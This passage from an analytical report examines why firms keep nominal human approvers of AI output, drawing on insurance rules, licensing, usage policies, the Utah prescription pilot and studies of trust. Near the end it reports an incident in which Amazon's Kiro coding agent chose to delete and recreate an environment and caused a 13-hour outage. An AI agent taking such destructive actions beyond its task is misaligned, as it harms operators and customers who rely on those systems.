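There seems to be no public evidence that insurers give discounts for human approval of AI output. Francis-Pike and colleagues expect firms with strong AI controls to get better prices, but they give no figures. Trout and colleagues propose a pricing formula that starts with the expected loss and adjusts it for the type of system, the industry and the risk of many simultaneous claims. Human oversight would presumably lower the adjustment for the system. As precedents, they cite discounts of up to 25% for good security in cyber insurance and price differences of up to about 40% based on engineering reports in nuclear insurance.

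Insurers may give such discounts privately, since firms negotiate many of these policies individually. But they have little data for setting them. Leung and colleagues found no published claims record for any of the new AI products, and two of the main sellers had been offering theirs for less than two years. Without claims data or tests of approvers, an insurer can't know whether human review prevents 2% of losses or 40%.

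An approver may still help a firm get cover or better terms. *The AI Coverage Gap*, by the law firm Lathrop GPM, advises companies facing AI exclusions to strengthen "human oversight, supervision and approval". This could impress an underwriter at renewal, but human approval does not restore cover once a policy contains one of the ISO exclusions.

### When the firm's answer is false

A firm that exaggerates its human review on an insurance application may lose its coverage. United Policyholders' *Policyholders Should Negotiate To Limit AI Exclusions At Renewal* (2026) warns that insurers may try to *rescind* policies, or cancel them retroactively from their start date, because of incomplete or imprecise answers about AI. After rescission, the insurer usually refunds the premium but pays no claims, even those unrelated to the false answer.

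The best-known precedent comes from cyber insurance. International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, told the insurer Travelers that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Hackers attacked the company with ransomware in May 2022, shortly after its policy began. Travelers investigated and said that the company used multi-factor authentication only for its firewall, although it had stated in its application that it also used it for remote and administrator access. Travelers sued in July to rescind the policy. The company agreed within weeks, so no court ruled on Travelers' argument.

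The closest equivalent for human review would be a software company that tells its insurer a person approves every command its coding agents run. If its programmers turn off permission checks, as many Claude Code users do, that statement is false, and the company's logs will show it.

Nominal approval is harder for an insurer to challenge. If a firm answered "yes" when asked whether a qualified person reviews all output, it can point out that someone signed every time. If the form doesn't define "review", a court may interpret the word in the firm's favor. The insurer would have a stronger case if it had asked how long reviewers spend on each decision or what share of planted errors they catch.

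In most American states, the insurer also has to show that the false answer was material, which roughly means that the truth would have changed the price or its decision to sell the policy. This is harder if the insurer asks about human review but charges the same price whatever the answer. A discount for review would reward firms for having nominal approvers, but it would also help the insurer prove that a false answer about review was material.

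British law offers a milder remedy for careless mistakes by businesses. If the insurer would have charged more had it known the truth, it can reduce the payment in proportion, so a firm that paid 75% of the proper premium would receive 75% of its claim. If the firm misled the insurer deliberately or recklessly, the insurer can keep the premium and pay nothing.

Suppose a firm saves $25,000 a year by falsely telling its insurer that humans review what its AI does, and has a 2% chance each year of a $5 million claim. Ignoring refunded premiums, the lie would lose the firm money on average if the insurer rescinded the policy after more than a quarter of such claims. But this deters only a firm that knows its answer is false, and the person who fills in the form may have seen the review policy without ever watching an approver work.

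## Signatures required by licences, contracts and payment rules

Some documents have no effect without a signature, so a firm may be unable to sell them without a human approver. A pharmacist, for example, can't fill a prescription unless a licensed prescriber has authorised it, however accurate the software that produced it. By contrast, an insurer may pay a claim whether or not anyone approved the AI's output.

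### Licences

Most of these rules are much older than AI. In US federal courts, a lawyer must sign every motion she files for a client, and the court strikes an unsigned motion unless she signs it promptly. US states generally require a licensed engineer to seal the drawings for a large building.

In the model above, such a rule makes the presence benefit, *B*, as large as the transaction's entire profit. If a telehealth company earns $30 on each prescription it renews, it will pay a doctor $5 to sign, but the rule gives it no reason to pay her to read the file as well.

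The doctor may have her own reason to read what she signs, because she could lose her licence. For the approver in the model to spend 5.5 minutes on a decision, approving an error had to cost her about $200 on average, ignoring any trouble over delays. If the doctor's licence is worth $2 million in future earnings, a one-in-10,000 chance of losing it over each missed error would match that $200, though few other approvers have that much to lose.

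A signature requirement works only if somebody is likely to discover that the signer didn't read the document. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, the lawyer Steven Schwartz researched a brief with ChatGPT, which invented several court decisions. Schwartz couldn't practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without reading any of the cases it cited. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the invented cases, and the judge fined the two men and their firm $5,000. Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look up citations, but a patient whose doctor signs a renewal for the wrong drug without reading it may never connect the drug with her symptoms.

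Engineering boards require more than a review. An engineer may seal only drawings prepared under her "responsible charge", meaning that she directed and supervised the work. Sealing someone else's finished drawings is misconduct, known as "plan stamping", even if the drawings contain no mistakes. If boards apply this rule strictly to AI, an engineer who only approves what the software produces will be breaking the rule.

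### Payment for a doctor's reading

Health insurers can also create a demand for signatures. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, pays for many scans in two parts, one for taking the images and one for a physician's interpretation. If only software interprets a chest X-ray, nobody can claim the second part.

The fee for interpreting a chest X-ray is around $10, however long the physician takes. A radiologist who spends three minutes on each one earns $200 an hour, and one who signs an AI's draft after 30 seconds earns $1,200. The payment rule therefore encourages radiologists to sign quickly, though professional pride and the risk of a malpractice suit discourage them from rushing.

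### What AI developers require of their customers

A deployer's contract with the developer may also require an approver. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who uses its models, including businesses that build products on them. When a model recommends, for example, a treatment, a loan refusal or the rejection of a job applicant, the policy requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" the recommendation before anyone acts on it. The reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation and "remains responsible for the accuracy and appropriateness of what is delivered or decided".

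OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The areas include medicine, employment, credit and insurance. A year earlier, the policies referred to "high-stakes decisions". The new wording fits agents better because it expressly includes transactions and submissions. For example, an agent that files a visa application takes an action that matters a great deal to the applicant, even though it may not have decided anything.

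Both companies leave reviewing to the deployer. A lender that lets a model refuse loans by itself is in breach, and the developer can cut off its access. The developer can also cite the breach if a rejected borrower sues, much as Tschider describes developers citing their manuals. The requirement costs the developer almost nothing, since the lender pays the reviewer.

A six-second click would breach Anthropic's policy because it isn't a meaningful review by a qualified person. It might satisfy OpenAI's policy, which doesn't define "human review". The difference may be small in practice, because a developer can see what its model produced but usually can't see whether anyone at the lender read it, and neither policy requires deployers to measure how many errors their reviewers catch.

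Anthropic has changed its rules on when a person must review a model's output. In August 2025, it limited the requirement to output that reaches consumers and excluded dealings between businesses. The current policy covers decisions about individuals even when only the firm's own staff see the output, as in hiring. But a model can pay an insurance claim or approve care ordered by a clinician without human review if the decision is wholly favourable to the person and the law allows it. Like the state insurance laws described earlier, the policy requires review where a mistake would hurt the customer. It also exempts software that applies a fixed rule without judging the individual. That exemption might cover a system such as Cigna's PxDx if it were built on Claude.

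### When an agent goes shopping

When an AI agent buys something for a customer, the customer is usually the approver. If she later disputes the charge, her confirmation helps determine who bears the loss.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, creates evidence for payment disputes. If the customer is present, she approves a "cart mandate", a digitally signed record of the exact items and price. If she wants the AI agent to shop while she is away, she signs an "intent mandate" in advance, with conditions such as a maximum price. OpenAI and Stripe published a rival scheme the same month. The customer confirms the purchase in a chat, and the agent receives a payment token limited to one merchant and a maximum amount.

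Suppose a shopper asks for running shoes under $120 and the agent buys a pair that she doesn't want and can't return. If she signed the cart, the merchant can show that she approved that pair, but if she signed only an intent mandate, they can argue about whether the shoes fitted her instructions. Who pays depends on the law and the card networks' rules, not on the protocol.

In the United States, Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. A transfer is unauthorised if someone else starts it without the consumer's actual authority and she gets no benefit from it. She loses at most $50 if she reports it promptly. But if she gives her card to someone who spends more than she allowed, she is fully liable under the official commentary until she tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers.

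An agent that overspends is much like a friend who overspends, so the customer may have to pay. The comparison is imperfect because the regulation refers to a "person", which an AI agent isn't. A court could treat the agent as the customer's tool, which would also make the transfer hers. If a criminal hijacked the agent, she would have a much better argument that she never authorised the payment. The bank has to prove that she authorised it, and a signed record of her confirmation would help.

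Credit card law caps a customer's loss from unauthorised charges at $50, but it counts a charge as authorised if the person who made it appeared to have the customer's permission. Card networks decide whether the merchant or the customer's bank absorbs a fraudulent charge. With online purchases, the merchant can often pass that loss to the bank by having the customer prove her identity at checkout, so merchants already know that a recorded confirmation can save them money.

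Contract law doesn't require the customer to approve anything. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which almost every US state has adopted, two electronic agents can form a binding contract even if no human reviewed what they did. But the Act's error-correction rule gives sellers a reason to ask for approval. A customer who types 10 instead of 1 while ordering from a shop's automated system can cancel if the system gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error, as long as she notifies the shop promptly, follows its reasonable instructions for returning the goods and hasn't benefited from them. The shop can't remove this right through its terms and conditions, but the right doesn't apply if the shop shows her the order and asks her to confirm it.

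The rule depends on whether she had the opportunity to correct the mistake, so the shop is equally protected if she clicks without looking. It also covers only errors an individual makes when dealing with someone else's electronic agent. If her own agent orders ten, she may have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which usually protects her less.

Customers may be better approvers than most employees. A shopper knows what she wanted and how much she meant to spend, and the money is hers. But if her agent asks her to confirm every small purchase, she will probably stop reading the requests.

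### An eye exam that no doctor reads

Firms have occasionally removed an approver whom a licence or payment rule seemed to require, and the timing can help show why the approver was there. A firm that wanted the approver mainly for accuracy would probably remove them once the software was good enough, while a firm that wanted a signature would probably keep them until the rule changed.

The eye-screening system IDx-DR looks for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software decides whether she needs to see a specialist. In a trial with 900 patients, it detected 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others. The FDA authorised it in 2018.

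The doctor who used to read retinal photographs also provided a service the clinic could bill for and a person who could be held liable. The software's maker took over the liability and insured it. American billing codes for retinal images had covered review by clinical staff and interpretation by a physician, and in January 2021 a third code took effect for analysis by autonomous software. Clinics could then bill for an exam that no human had interpreted, almost three years after the FDA had accepted that the software worked.

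Accuracy was therefore necessary but not enough. The case can't fully separate the effects of the technology from those of the rules, because the FDA changed the software's legal status in response to the trial. It is also weak evidence about nominal approvers, since the specialists had been reading the photographs themselves. Patients with a positive result still see a specialist, who can catch a false alarm but not a missed case.

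### Utah keeps the doctor's name

Utah's experiment with prescription renewals is a closer test. An AI system from Doctronic, a telehealth company, asks patients about their symptoms, side effects and other medicines, then decides whether to renew a prescription originally written by a clinician. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and excludes controlled substances.

The terms are in the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although it is titled a draft, both sides had signed it in October 2025. The state's licensing division agreed not to act against Doctronic for letting the AI authorise prescription renewals. It also agreed not to discipline a doctor who relies on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no contact with the patient. Utah can't waive federal law, but the Associated Press's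 *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it won't intervene.

Utah thus kept the doctor's signature on renewals she no longer decides. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, every renewal goes out under a physician's name and licence, even when the AI sends it straight to the pharmacy. The office argues that this puts "an accountable practitioner behind every order", but the licensing division has promised not to hold her accountable for these renewals. In the later stages of the pilot, the state will allow her to be an approver in name only.

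She may still be accountable to patients, who keep all their rights to sue. The office requires companies in its refill pilots to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI, or to insure themselves. Fortune (2026) reports that Doctronic has such a policy. A start-up that insures itself would protect patients less, because it might not be able to pay a large claim. Michelle Mello, a health law professor quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, thinks it is unclear whether an AI company will bear the responsibility that a signing doctor normally does, because courts have rarely had to consider the question.

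Under the pilot's original plan, doctors would check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached the pharmacy, and every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it did. They would then check only 5% to 10% each month. The office later made the first step harder, so each group of medicines now needs 250 filled prescriptions and the office's approval before it can advance.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When she didn't, she asked for more information, and a second doctor looked at the case. For every 100 requests, that comes to roughly:

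| What the AI did | What the doctors thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | First doctor agreed | 66 |
| Recommended renewal | Only the second doctor agreed | 4 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither agreed | 2 |
| Referred the case to a doctor | Referral was appropriate | 19 |
| Referred the case to a doctor | AI was too cautious | 9 |

These doctors questioned about one in 11 recommended renewals, so their approval was evidently not a formality. Doctronic, which employed them, would have benefited if they had approved everything, because it needed high agreement to move to the next phase.

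The figures are less informative about the AI's safety. The second doctor saw only the renewals that the first questioned, so nobody knows how many bad ones the first approved. Slides from the State of Utah report that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other, which is reassuring only if the clinicians read carefully. After about three months, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious incidents. But even if doctors found no dangerous error in 250 renewals, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

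The reviewing doctors also helped the state defend the pilot politically. On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact and called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) declined because a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill. After seven months, the pilot was still in its first phase. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that Utah nevertheless approved three more health pilots in October that could eventually run without human review.

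Doctronic had doctors in all 50 states when it applied, and nothing about its software tied it to Utah. It chose to start there partly because the state had a well-developed programme for waiving rules, which is good evidence that licensing law kept the decision with doctors elsewhere. Better technology also mattered, since Utah would probably not have agreed to test a system that often chose the wrong drug. But before it had any results from the pilot, Doctronic proposed to end advance review after 250 patients, so it apparently didn't think the reviews were worth continuing for long. By contrast, no licensing rule requires a person to approve what coding agents do, and Anthropic made automated checks the default once its classifier outperformed human testers.

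A contract may still require review after the law stops requiring it. Anthropic's policy would probably require a company running a similar service on Claude to have a doctor review each prescription renewal in advance, even after Utah no longer did. The company could argue that the AI was only carrying out the original doctor's decision, but deciding whether a drug is still suitable takes some judgment.

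### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain changed its rule before self-driving cars were on sale. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise cars that can drive themselves as safely as a careful and competent human driver. A company must take responsibility for how each authorised car drives. If the car needs someone on board who can take over, that person can't be prosecuted for how it drives itself. They must still respond when the car signals them to take control, and they remain responsible for matters such as insurance. If the car doesn't need anyone on board to take over, a licensed operator oversees the journey.

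The company can be fined or lose its authorisation, and hiding safety information from the regulator is a crime. Under a 2018 Act, the car's insurer compensates the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer.

The immunity applies only to authorised cars. A safety driver testing an unauthorised one, as Rafaela Vasquez was for Uber, could still face prosecution, and so could someone using a driver-assistance system like Tesla's Autopilot. The Act also makes it an offence to market such a system in a way that might convince people the car can drive itself.

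The government planned to have the Act fully in force in the second half of 2027. Manufacturers will then be able to either seek authorisation and answer for the car's driving, or sell much the same software as driver assistance and leave the customer responsible. If a manufacturer could meet the safety standard but still required a supervising driver, the most likely reason would be that it wanted someone else to take the blame.

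## Whether a human approver wins public trust

A firm may keep a human approver because its customers want one, even when no law or contract requires one. Researchers test for this preference by describing the same decision or service to different people and changing only who is responsible for it.

### The 2019 experiments on medical AI

Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, found that people were less willing to use medical care from an AI than from a human. In one experiment, they offered participants a free stress diagnosis. According to *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, 40% signed up when a human would make the diagnosis and 26% when a computer would, although the stated accuracy was the same. In another experiment, participants were willing to pay less for automated care.

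This resistance disappeared when the AI only supported a human's decision. In advice published by NYU Stern, the business school where he worked, Bonezzi suggested enlisting physicians "to verify and endorse" the AI's recommendations, which is roughly an approver's job.

*Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (Pezzo and Beckstead, 2020) reanalysed three of the experiments, in which participants compared providers with different success rates. Participants preferred the AI when it performed better than the human, and accuracy affected their preferences two to three times as much as the type of provider did. *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2020) replied that people weigh their resistance to AI against other considerations. Either way, a firm whose AI clearly outperforms its staff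 may not need an approver to attract patients, as long as patients believe the performance figures.

### A doctor who checks the AI's advice

Later experiments suggest that a doctor who checks an AI's work reassures people less than one who makes the decision. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people identical medical advice and attributed it to a doctor, an AI, or both. People rated the advice as more reliable and more empathetic when it was attributed to a doctor rather than an AI, by at least 0.2 standard deviations, a small effect. Attributing it to both made no detectable difference compared with the AI alone, although the first of the two studies would probably have detected an improvement of 0.27 standard deviations.

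The second study also let participants save a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the advice. Of those who read about a chatbot whose answers a doctor reviewed, 22.9% saved the link, compared with 18.5% for the chatbot alone and 19.3% for the doctor alone. These differences could be due to chance.

Other experiments compare a doctor who uses AI with one who doesn't. *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients’ Trust* (Chen and Cui, 2025) found that 1,762 American adults trusted a doctor less, and were less inclined to seek her help, if the description said she used AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 1,276 adults, average willingness to make an appointment fell from 3.61 points to 3.16 when the doctor used AI for diagnosis.

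Neither study shows how much a doctor adds to an AI, because no group read about an AI working alone. But in Chen and Cui's experiment, a doctor who used AI also did worse than one whose description didn't mention AI. Where the law allows, a clinic may therefore gain more from not mentioning its AI than from advertising the doctor who approves its output.

### Job applicants

The strongest evidence that people want a human comes from hiring. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features the researchers set at random. Each of 1,919 US job seekers made eight choices between two hiring systems. The table shows how much each feature raised the chance that they would choose a system:

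| Feature | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A human decides after the AI makes suggestions | 28.7 |
| The AI screens applicants, then a human decides among those who pass | 25.7 |
| A human reviews rejections on appeal | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 |
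| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | 28.5 |

The first two rows compare each arrangement with an AI that decides alone. Respondents valued having a human decision-maker about as much as cutting wrongful rejections by two-thirds.

Respondents gave almost as much credit to a human who never sees the applicants the AI rejects. An employer may therefore win most of the goodwill without having anyone review the AI's rejections. But many may have missed this difference because, judging by their pay, they spent only about five minutes on the survey.

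The choices were hypothetical, and respondents gave up nothing by choosing a human decision-maker. Employers also lose less by annoying an applicant than shops do by annoying a customer. Respondents rated their intention to apply to employers that use AI in hiring at 3.24 out of 5 on average, but the legitimacy of the practice at only 2.85. Some people evidently apply to employers whose methods they dislike, so an employer that dropped its human decision-maker might lose fewer applicants than the table suggests.

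### Public services and loans

Studies of public services disagree on whether a human approver wins trust. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) asked 223 people to imagine a city that uses AI to find illegal holiday rentals. In one version, the AI decided alone. In the other, it flagged possible cases, and a human evaluated them and made the final decision. The human's involvement explained about a third of the variation in ratings of the decision-maker's competence. It was also associated with a rise of 1.25 points in perceived fairness on a seven-point scale.

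Yurrita and colleagues contrast this with two earlier studies in which a human only supervised the AI, either checking every decision or stepping in when the AI was unsure. Neither study found a significant difference from full automation. One of them, published in 2023 by several members of the same team, looked at loans. Wang and colleagues cite another loan study, in which rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out.

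The results would make sense if people valued a human who decides but not one who only supervises. This would also explain why a doctor's support for a chatbot did so little in the experiment by Reis and colleagues. But the studies also differ in their settings and questions, so the human's role may not explain the results.

In *Balancing Automation and Discretion* (Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues, 2026), 43 participants used a kiosk to renew an identity card and apply for social housing. The AI either decided alone, decided under human supervision, or advised a human who decided. Ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, but with about 14 people in each, the study could have missed even a fairly large effect. In interviews, participants said they wanted human oversight to be meaningful rather than symbolic.

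If people prefer that a human make the decision, a firm has a reason to call its approver the decision-maker, as Cigna's plans did, even if she never changes the system's output.

### Does the review have to be real?

Participants in these experiments were never told that a reviewer spent only a few seconds on each case or almost never changed the result. An earlier study, *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023), came closest. In December 2019, the researchers asked 2,143 UK residents to choose between systems for issuing visas and parking permits. In one version, an administrator processed the application "with 100% of the decision made by the computer algorithm", which fairly describes a nominal approver. In others, the algorithm's share was as low as 25%.

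Respondents were more likely to accept a system for visas or location-based parking permits if the human made 75% of the decision. For need-based permits, which gave officials more discretion, they preferred the human's share to be no more than 25%. Perhaps they worried that officials would be arbitrary or play favourites.

All these effects were small compared with those of cost and accuracy, and the human's share of the decision had even less effect on how fair people thought the systems were. But respondents objected less to expensive location-based permits when a human made most of the decision, which is some evidence that people will pay for human involvement. Every option included the administrator, so the experiment can't show how much people value a nominal approver compared with having none.

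Patients may care how a doctor uses AI, at least if they can see it. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (2026), Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues asked people in Germany to imagine four visits to an eye doctor. In the first experiment, with 489 participants, trust in the doctor's decisions averaged 5.28 out of 7 when she used no AI, 5.37 when an AI highlighted features in the images, and 5.00 when the AI also suggested a diagnosis.

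In the second experiment, with 570 participants, some of the doctors formed their own view before looking at the AI's suggestion. Trust in doctors who got a suggested diagnosis was about 5.4 when they judged first and 4.9 when they looked at the images and the AI's output together. A suggested diagnosis no longer lowered trust significantly when the doctor judged first. Several participants said they feared that doctors would rely too much on the AI, and some suggested that doctors form their own view first.

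A clinic might therefore earn more trust by having doctors give their own opinion before they look at the AI's. The added trust may not change what patients do, since the order of the two opinions had no clear effect on whether participants would follow the doctor's advice. The participants were also mostly students, with an average age of 25, and older patients may react differently.

Most customers can't watch a review and know only what the firm tells them about it. A firm can therefore often earn their trust by describing a careful review, whether or not one takes place.

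### What people say they want

Surveys usually find stronger support for human review than experiments do. In *Exploring patient and clinician opinions, perspectives and acceptance*, a survey about diagnosing prostate cancer, 94% of patients were comfortable with AI if a pathologist remained responsible for the report, but only 23% were comfortable with an AI that ruled out cancer by itself. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites an older survey in which 57% of respondents found automated résumé screening unacceptable.

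A patient who agrees that a pathologist should be responsible might answer differently if it meant waiting another week for her results or paying $100 more. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) describes a survey in which 54% of respondents thought AI would make fairer decisions than a human, while 33% thought a human would.

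People don't always prefer a human when they make an actual choice. In *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), 292 participants chose between predictions from an algorithm and from an equally accurate person. They chose the algorithm 66% of the time. The share was seven percentage points higher if they could adjust the recommendation afterwards, but they were less likely to adjust the worst recommendations, and their decisions became less accurate overall. Participants made the adjustments themselves, so the experiment shows that people like to have the final say, but not that they want a firm's employee to have it.

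### Humanwashing

Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing" for language about human involvement that makes an AI system look as good as possible without revealing its weaknesses. They think the phrase "human in the loop" makes this easy because it has two meanings. An engineer may use it for someone who receives information about a machine and sends commands back. In everyday speech, someone "in the loop" is kept informed but isn't expected to act. A firm can use the phrase in the everyday sense and let customers assume that its reviewers control the AI.

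They don't measure how many firms do this, but they propose surveying the people who review AI decisions and asking, among other things, how often they overrule the AI.

Gurtu (2026) goes further in *'Human-in-the-Loop' is the industry's most comfortable lie*, claiming that most vendors who advertise a human in the loop supply only a dashboard that someone could theoretically check. He gives no figures, and he runs a company that sells an alternative. Humanwashing is plausibly common, since it costs vendors little and customers can rarely detect it, but neither source shows how common it is.

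### When a claim about human review is deceptive

In the United States, a claim to consumers is unlawfully deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces this rule, doesn't have to prove that the firm meant to mislead anyone. EU law has a similar test, under which even a factually correct claim can be misleading because of its overall presentation.

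Suppose a telehealth company advertises that a doctor reviews every prescription, but its doctors click "approve" after six seconds. The company could argue that clicking counts as review. A regulator could reply that customers would expect the doctor to read their file, and could cite experiments like those above to argue that customers care whether the doctor does. A company that advertises only a "human in the loop" is harder to challenge because it promises so little. A firm takes a greater risk if it says its reviewers catch the AI's mistakes but has never measured how often they do, since the FTC expects advertisers to have evidence for factual claims before they make them.

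The best-known cases about AI advertising involve firms that exaggerated their technology. In 2024, two investment advisers agreed to pay the US Securities and Exchange Commission a total of $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI. The same year, the FTC acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. There is no well-known case of a regulator punishing a firm for exaggerating its human review. The patients suing Cigna and UnitedHealth do rely on promises of human decisions, but those are private lawsuits over the terms of insurance plans.

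### Someone to answer for the decision

Customers may still value an approver who rarely changes anything, because they may want somebody who can explain a decision, take responsibility for it and listen to their objections. In *Patients’ Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics*, all but three participants in focus groups would choose a radiology practice that used AI if they might have a serious neurological disease. But they wanted radiologists to remain responsible for the final diagnosis.

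The hiring experiment offers some support for this view. Having a human raised the chance that applicants would choose a system by 28.5 percentage points when it wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants, 28.9 points at 20% and 23.9 points at 30%. The value of an appeal didn't rise with the error rate either. If applicants had wanted these procedures mainly to correct mistakes, they should have valued them more when the system made more mistakes. Wang and colleagues suggest that applicants may see such procedures as a sign of respect, though applicants may also have doubted that a human would correct many errors.

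However, an approver who signs without reading can't explain the decision, and the customer may not even know her name. Wang and colleagues point out that a nominal human gives a rejected applicant nothing to invoke. The approver could become useful if customers could contact her and she then opened the file. But a firm could offer the same review through an appeals desk, without having anyone sign every decision.

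## What nominal approval does to the safety of AI agents

When a firm keeps a nominal approver for an AI agent's actions because it wants legal cover or customer goodwill, the agent is about as safe as it would be without her. She makes it less safe only if her presence changes something else, such as which other controls the firm buys or how it investigates accidents.

### Controls the firm might leave out

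A firm can limit the damage an agent does without relying on anyone's attention. It can let the agent read a database but not delete anything from it. It can make actions reversible, for example by keeping deleted files for 30 days. It can run the agent in a *sandbox*, an environment from which the agent can't reach other systems. Or it can have a second AI model check each action.

A firm that is rewarded for having an approver can still have reason to buy controls such as a sandbox. In the simple model, the reward doesn't change what a sandbox is worth to the firm. Suppose errors do $20 of expected harm per decision, the firm pays for half of it, and a sandbox that prevents 80% of the harm costs $3 per decision. The sandbox saves the firm $8, which is more than it costs, so the firm buys it with or without an approver.

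Employing an approver can stop the firm from buying the sandbox in two ways. If she lets the firm shift blame, so that it pays for only a tenth of the harm, the sandbox saves it just $1.60. If managers wrongly believe that she already catches 80% of errors, the sandbox also appears to save only $1.60. If she really catches 5%, employing her raises the expected harm per decision from $4, with a sandbox and no approver, to $19.

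This step rests mostly on argument rather than evidence, as does Green's similar point about government agencies that adopt faulty algorithms. No study seems to have compared the controls at firms that have approvers with those at similar firms that don't.

Some firms use several controls at once. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three companies that use Claude Code with automated checks. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers also block the most dangerous commands in their settings. Gusto, a payroll software company, routes its agents' connections to other tools through a proxy that limits what the agents can do. Anthropic published these accounts to promote its product, so the companies are probably more careful than most.

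Restrictions also remain more effective than prompts when users get tired. In Claude Code, a rule that forbids a command still applies after the user turns off permission prompts, according to Anthropic's documentation.

### An outage at Amazon Web Services

In December 2025, an approval requirement and an access restriction failed together at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on, according to people who spoke to the Financial Times. This caused a 13-hour outage of a tool that customers in parts of mainland China use to track their spending. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* reports that Kiro normally needs two people to sign off before it pushes changes. But it had the same permissions as the engineer using it, and those were broader than they should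 have been.

Amazon called the outage "user error, not AI error", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The company pointed out that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. In a public reply, Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, and said no customer had contacted it about the interruption.

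Narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion regardless of what anyone had approved. That fits the argument about displaced controls, but it doesn't show that Amazon neglected permissions because it trusted the sign-off, since firms also misconfigure access for other reasons.

Amazon responded with what it called "numerous safeguards". The only one it named was mandatory peer review for access to production systems, which customers depend on. A peer must actually examine the request to have a chance of noticing that it would give an engineer too much access.

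### Does blaming a person end the investigation?

If an approver becomes a moral crumple zone, investigators may stop once they have found her mistake. The firm then leaves the system's design unchanged, and the next approver can make the same mistake.

Amazon's response to the December outage only partly fits this pattern. The company blamed a user, but it also changed its safeguards. Its public explanation doesn't address Kiro's choice to delete the environment. An engineer with the same excessive permissions could also have deleted it, but most engineers would probably have looked for a smaller fix first. An investigation confined to permissions wouldn't explain why Kiro didn't. Amazon has a formal internal process for reviewing errors, so it may have examined this privately.

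A second case followed in March 2026, when Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents in one week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that customers couldn't check out or see prices for six hours during one of them. Amazon says only one of the incidents involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

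Amazon nevertheless described the cause of that incident as "unrelated to AI". The engineer was much like an approver, since the advice could do no harm until someone acted on it. If a firm attributes the result entirely to the person who accepted bad advice, almost no accident involving an approver will count as an AI accident. But Amazon also admitted that its systems had let the error spread further than they should have, and it updated its internal guidance.

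The Financial Times saw two versions of a document for an Amazon meeting about the outages. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, and the second didn't. It is unclear whether the deletion corrected a mistake or steered the meeting away from a cause that several incidents shared. Amazon says that none of the March incidents involved AI-written code and that the newspaper corrected some of its initial claims.

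In these cases, a firm publicly blamed its staff while repairing its systems. The cases are weak evidence that blame prevents repairs, and that part of the argument remains unproven for AI agents.

### Did Amazon add a sign-off rule?

The Financial Times also reported that Amazon had responded to the outages by adding approvers. According to *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the website's technology, wrote in a briefing note that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

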